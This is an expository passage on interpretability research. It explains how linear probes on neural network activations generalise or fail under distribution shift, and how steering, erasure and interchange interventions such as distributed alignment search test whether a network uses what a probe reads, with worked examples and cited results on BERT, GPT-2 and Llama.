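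They then applied the detectors, without retraining, to word problems that the model solved in written steps. Accuracy was about 85%, almost as high as for detectors trained on the written steps. A regression on the digit's value failed in both settings, while probes that gave each digit its own direction or read an angle worked, as the research on circular number codes would predict. The detectors did transfer, but the shift in inputs was modest, since the problems involved only addition, the model wrote each step in the form a+b=c, and the probes still read the activation at the equals sign.

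In another case, a probe did badly on inputs that the network got wrong. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked language models to grade solutions to maths problems. Some solutions reached the right answer through reasoning with an obvious flaw, such as a missing step, and the models often accepted them. The researchers trained a linear probe on GPT-oss-20B's activations at the end of each solution, before the model began grading, to predict whether the reasoning was valid. They trained it only on solutions that the model went on to judge correctly. The probe was 89% accurate on held-out solutions of the same kind, but below 50% on flawed solutions that the model accepted.

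In the probe's training data, the validity of the reasoning always matched the model's verdict, so the probe could have learned to predict either one. The two differed on flawed solutions that the model accepted, and there the probe's predictions matched the verdict more often than the validity. The average probability that probes gave to these solutions being valid rose from about 0.5 for probes trained at the start of the model's reasoning to over 0.8 for those trained just before the verdict.

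A new probe trained on all the groups still did little better than chance on the solutions the model misjudged. Sun, Yeo and colleagues conclude that a correct final answer corrupts the model's representation of the reasoning, but the model may instead never have detected the flaw. Either way, the model failed on these solutions too, so the result doesn't show a probe failing where the model succeeds.

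### Networks that memorised wrong labels

Conversely, a probe can generalise where the network doesn't. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on data with many labels replaced at random. The networks learned the wrong labels almost perfectly and did badly on new images. In one test with handwritten digits, about 72% of the training labels were wrong, and the network classified only 34% of new images correctly. A probe on its later layers, although fitted to the same faulty labels, classified more than 80% correctly.

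This probe finds the main directions of variation for each class and assigns an image to the class whose directions fit it best. Logistic regression and several other simple probes did about as well overall, probably because the correct label was still the most common one for each digit. About 28% of the images of a 7 were labelled 7, and about 8% had each of the other nine labels. A network with enough capacity can memorise every mislabelled image, while a simple probe does better by predicting the most common label. The hidden layers evidently kept images of the same digit close enough together for this to work, even though the network didn't use that closeness in its output.

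Language models can also keep computing the right answer on inputs whose wrong answers they have memorised. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit sums, 5% of which had random wrong answers. Partway through training, the network answered nearly all of the mislabelled sums correctly, though it had never seen their correct answers. Later it learned the wrong answers, while still solving new sums almost perfectly.

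Du and colleagues examined the trained network by applying its own output layer to earlier activations. They avoided a trained probe here because a linear classifier can predict the first digit of a sum well just by memorising pairs of leading digits. On the sums with wrong labels, the activations at the third of the network's four layers gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong one about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

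A reading of the third layer would therefore often disagree with the network's final answer on these sums, and κ would be low. The network could still be using what that layer contains. In a second task, Du and colleagues trained a network on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers. The network could have memorised the wrong answers without working out who Adam's mentor was, but it became substantially worse at recalling them when Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the activations.

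## Changing the activations to test whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can reproduce a network's answers, and even many of its mistakes, without reading anything the network uses. To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, a researcher has to change the activations during a run and check whether the output changes as she predicted.

Networks often encode properties that their task doesn't require, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with any decision. They then trained small non-linear probes to tell past from present tense in ordinary sentences, where guessing would be 50% accurate. On one type of network the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with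 82.9% when the network was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

Much of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which already carried information from other text. When the networks started from random vectors, the two figures were 63.1% and 63.8%. Ravichander and colleagues also tested a network that had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. Probes still detected the c with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower in smaller networks.

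These results show that the tasks didn't require the property, but not that changing the property in the activations would leave the output unchanged, since a network's output can depend on a feature that doesn't help it do the task.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let w be the film-review probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The simplest intervention, often called steering, adds a multiple of w to the activation:

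h′ = h + s·w

The researcher runs the network on an unfavourable review up to the probe's layer, replaces h with h′, which raises the probe's score by s, and then runs the remaining layers. If the network uses this direction, its answer should become more favourable. Marks and Tegmark tested their truth directions this way, and the repair of four number embeddings in Llama 3 1B was a related intervention.

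Erasing the direction removes whatever the activation contains along it:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

The probe now gives every review the same score. If the network needs this information and has no other source of it, its answers should get worse.

A swap, or interchange intervention, uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on both, then reruns the base with the source's value along w:

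h′ = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)w

The parts of the activation at right angles to w keep their values from the base. If w carries the sentiment towards the film that the network uses, the answer should now match the source's sentiment. She doesn't have to choose a strength s, because the network produced the new value when it processed the source.

All three can succeed with a direction that mixes the right feature with a confound. Suppose the earlier network, which stores opinion along u with strength 1 and length along v with strength 2, answers "favourable" whenever u·h is positive. A probe trained on reviews whose length matches their opinion learns w = (u + 2v)/√5. For an unfavourable review, u·h starts at −1, and the table gives its value after each intervention. The source for each swap is a favourable review of the opposite length.

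| Intervention | Length matches opinion, as in training | Length contradicts opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 3w | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Erasing w | 0 | −1.6 |
| Swapping along w | 1 | −2.2 |

On the familiar reviews, all three interventions suggest that the network uses the probe's direction. Adding and swapping make the answer favourable, and erasing removes the information the network needs to answer. On the new reviews, erasing does no harm and swapping pushes the answer the wrong way. Swapping values only between familiar reviews would not reveal this, so a researcher has to repeat the test on the inputs where the probe fails. Adding w has the same effect on both kinds of review, because w always includes some of u.

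She also needs to compare w with random directions, since a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network. The steering vector for types of reasoning, for example, did little better than random ones. But w would easily pass this test even though most of it is length, because it has a cosine of 0.45 with u, and a random direction barely overlaps with u. If she suspects a particular confound, she can also add a direction for that confound alone and check whether the answer changes.

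### Erasing a property from BERT

Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often recover the property from what remains. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a linear probe, erased the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict.

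| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions erased, of 768 | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After erasing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

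The first row shows why the random control matters. Erasing grammatical relations almost destroyed BERT's predictions, but it also removed nearly the whole activation, and removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage. The result for parts of speech is more convincing. In the last row, a probe can clearly read the information, but removing it does no harm, at least at this layer. Across six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance was only 0.09, though six is a very small sample.

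The kind of errors that erasure causes also matters. Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT's activations cut its accuracy at predicting hidden words from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. For 12,700 hidden determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. We would expect errors like these from a network that had lost information about parts of speech.

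Erasure can still remove features that only correlate with the property. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the film-review network uses length. She trains a probe for length on reviews where length matches opinion, and the probe learns the same mixed direction w. Erasing w reduces u·h to 0 on these reviews, so the network's accuracy falls to chance. She wrongly concludes that the network used length, although it never read v.

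*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a largest-margin probe can give weight to the network's task features even when the property's own features would classify every example perfectly. This happens if the task features also separate the labels of the examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the margin.

They also tested this on classifiers trained with the property held constant, so that the classifiers didn't use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the property was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the erasing probes' training data, repeated erasure eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier used negation. Erasing random directions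 as a control doesn't guard against this error, because the directions the probes find contain something the classifier needs. Erasure didn't reduce this classifier to guessing when the probes' training data lacked the correlation, so breaking the correlation helps.

To partly check whether erasing a property removed anything else, Elazar and colleagues gave the property's correct labels back to BERT as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

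### Finding a subspace to swap

The swap test requires a definite prediction. The researcher writes down a simple procedure that she thinks the network follows, including an intermediate variable z, and works out what the procedure would answer if z took its value from the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches that prediction:

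IIA = (number of swaps with the predicted answer) / (number of swaps)

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers yes when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If h₁ stored x₁, swapping it would make the network answer yes. But the swap gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the answer is no. Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives 0.60 and 1.28, whose sum is 1.88, and the answer is yes. The network does store x₁ separately, but along a direction that combines the two units.

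In a large network, a variable may take up several dimensions. Let Q be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The swap becomes

h′ = (I − QᵀQ)h_base + QᵀQh_source

so the part of the activation inside the subspace comes from the source and the rest from the base.

Distributed alignment search finds Q by gradient descent. At each step it swaps the current subspace between many pairs of inputs, measures the probability that the network gives to each predicted answer, and adjusts Q to reduce

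loss = −(1/N) Σ log P(predicted answer after the swap)

The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer, the position and the size of the subspace, k, although a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns k.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that took four objects and output whether the first pair had the same relation, equal or unequal, as the second. For the hypothesis that the network computes each pair's equality separately, a subspace of the first layer reached an IIA of 100%, while searching through groups of individual neurons gave at most 60%. For the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object, the IIA was close to the chance level of 50%.

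These scores are for the same pairs the search used, and a search with many adjustable numbers can find effects that the network doesn't normally use. When Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights, IIA rose above chance once the hidden layer was much larger than the input. The researcher therefore has to measure IIA on pairs she kept out of the search, and then on the new kind of input.

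A subspace with a perfect score can also have a misleading label. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each identifying one of the words. The subspace therefore encoded which two words were present, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

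### Do probes on causal variables survive a shift better?

If a network keeps using the same variable on new inputs, a probe placed where the network uses that variable might generalise better than a probe placed by convention. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their aim was to predict whether the model's answer was correct. They used five tasks:

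- Names: in a sentence such as "Anna and Paul went to the park, and Paul gave a ball to", give the name that appears only once.
- Prices: say whether a price lies between two bounds.
- Cities: name the country a city is in.
- Multiple choice: answer questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.
- Harry Potter: follow an instruction to pretend not to know the books when asked to identify a passage.

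For each task, they took a procedure from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to find its key variable. In the names task, this is whether the repeated name came first or second. Using only familiar prompts, they then trained one linear probe for correctness at the last token of the prompt and another of the same kind on the causal variables. The table gives the AUROCs after each of ten shifts.

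| Task and shift | Model's accuracy before and after | Probe at last prompt token | Probe on causal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| Names: reworded prompt | 98% → 71% | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| Prices: different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Prices: typing errors | 96% → 80% | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Cities: different language | 90% → 86% | 0.808 | 0.910 |
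| Cities: different examples in prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.858 | 0.917 |
| Multiple choice: different option symbols | 65% → 60% | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Multiple choice: distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.830 | 0.828 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.648 | 0.650 |

The two probes did equally well in the last four rows because the causal variable in those tasks was at the last prompt token. In the other six rows, the probe on the causal variables was always better, by an average of 0.11. On familiar prompts, the two probes tied at 0.955 for prices and 0.895 for cities, so testing on familiar inputs did not show which would transfer better.

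This is some of the best evidence that interventions can help researchers choose probes that generalise, but the two probes also differed in layer and position. In the cities task, for example, the causal variable was at the last token of the city's name, where a probe may do better partly because less of the altered prompt has affected the activation. Huang and colleagues also trained probes on activations outside the causal subspaces. Most of these transferred worse than the causal probes, but on the reworded names prompt one scored 0.749, compared with 0.665 for the causal probe.

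Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses swaps instead of a trained probe. For the names task it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the test prompt and record the value in the subspace for the name's position.
2. Insert that value into a familiar prompt that the model had answered correctly.
3. Check whether the model now gives the name that the inserted position implies.
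4. Repeat this with several familiar prompts and average the results.

If the value reliably produces the predicted name, the model probably computed the position correctly on the test prompt too, so its answer there is likely to be correct. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions on eight of the ten shifts, with an AUROC of 0.997 for Chinese names. But for longer Harry Potter passages, it scored 0.860, while the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.931. It also needs an extra run of the model for every familiar prompt.

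Huang and colleagues deliberately chose shifts that lowered the model's accuracy, and balanced each test set so that half of the model's answers were wrong. Their results therefore don't isolate cases in which the probe fails and the network succeeds. Their probes also predicted whether the model's answers were correct, rather than a task variable such as the name's position.

In some early-layer subspaces, swapping a value reliably changed the model's answer, but the subspaces were poor predictors of whether the original answer was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

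### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

A swap can produce exactly the predicted answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply copies its input x. It has three hidden units, and its output is y:

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. The copying goes through the third.

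We now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit unchanged, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's value. The first unit's values differ between the two inputs, and the swap used that difference to activate the dormant second unit. This works for every pair of numbers, so testing more pairs wouldn't reveal that the swap relies on a dormant unit.

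Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the names task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the name's position inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. They then measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger reduction reverses it.

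| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part the next weights cancel | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the next weights cancel | 127.5% | 63.1% |

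Swapping the MLP activation only along the learned direction had a substantial effect, although swapping the entire activation slightly increased the preference for the correct name. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, whereas the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that changing only 4% of answers is a failure to find the variable, so there was no successful explanation to call an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components may each supply part of a signal, so one alone may not change the answer. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues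 objected that almost any model will have some direction that replaces one fixed answer with another, so the experiment should use many training pairs and separate test pairs.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the copying network, the third unit is the right one to swap. After removing the part of its direction that the output weights cancel, they calculated that a swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8. They got this figure because they left the shortened vector at its reduced length. The swap formula requires a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5. The dormant-pathway direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because this network's output depends on a single direction and both vectors reduce to it. The test can't distinguish the two in this network, so the example neither supports nor refutes using the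 test in GPT-2.

The comparison with the whole activation seems more useful. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make it the general standard. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let g measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each dimension. For small changes, swapping along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

effect ≈ (d·Δ)(d·g)

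and swapping the whole activation has the effect Δ·g. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1). The inputs differ in a dimension that the output ignores, so the whole swap does nothing. But the direction halfway between them has an effect of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. The direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.5, which cancels it in the whole swap.

The usual loss for distributed alignment search keeps rewarding a stronger effect, so the search tends to find such directions. On a film-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping one learned direction at the end of the network moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, so that the search aimed to match the effect of swapping the whole activation.

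By this standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 was somewhat inflated. An ordinary probe is less prone to this problem because it isn't trained on how a swap changes the output. But its direction can still combine features that vary with the label and features that affect the output, so researchers should report the effect of swapping the whole activation alongside the effect of swapping only along the probe's direction.

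### When the intervention changes nothing

If changing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't change the network's answer, the network may not use that direction, or it may also have the same information elsewhere. Suppose a network calls a review favourable when the sum of two copies of the review's opinion is positive, and for a favourable review the copies are 1 and 2. Reversing the weaker copy lowers the sum from 3 to 1, so the answer stays favourable even though the network uses both copies. The researcher would have to measure the network's confidence to see the effect.

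Confidence may not reveal a backup pathway either. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components took over after the researchers disabled another component. Disabling the usual component then has little effect, even though the network relies on it in ordinary runs.

Later layers can also rebuild what the researcher erased. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The erasure removed only what a linear probe could read, and later layers could restore it from information at other word positions or in a non-linear form. The network may also have used a property before the layer where it is erased. Erasing information about where phrases start did no harm at BERT's last layer, but it did some harm at layers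 5 and 7 when BERT had to guess hidden words.

Sometimes a variable is spread over several components. Wu and colleagues searched for the name's position in GPT-2's individual attention heads at one layer and got an IIA of 0% for every head. The heads' combined output reached about 48%, so testing only individual heads would have suggested that none of them mattered.

After a null result, the researcher can train a new probe on the later layers of the altered run to see whether the property can be decoded there again. She can also intervene on several layers, positions or components at once, each time comparing the effect with that of changes of the same size in random directions.
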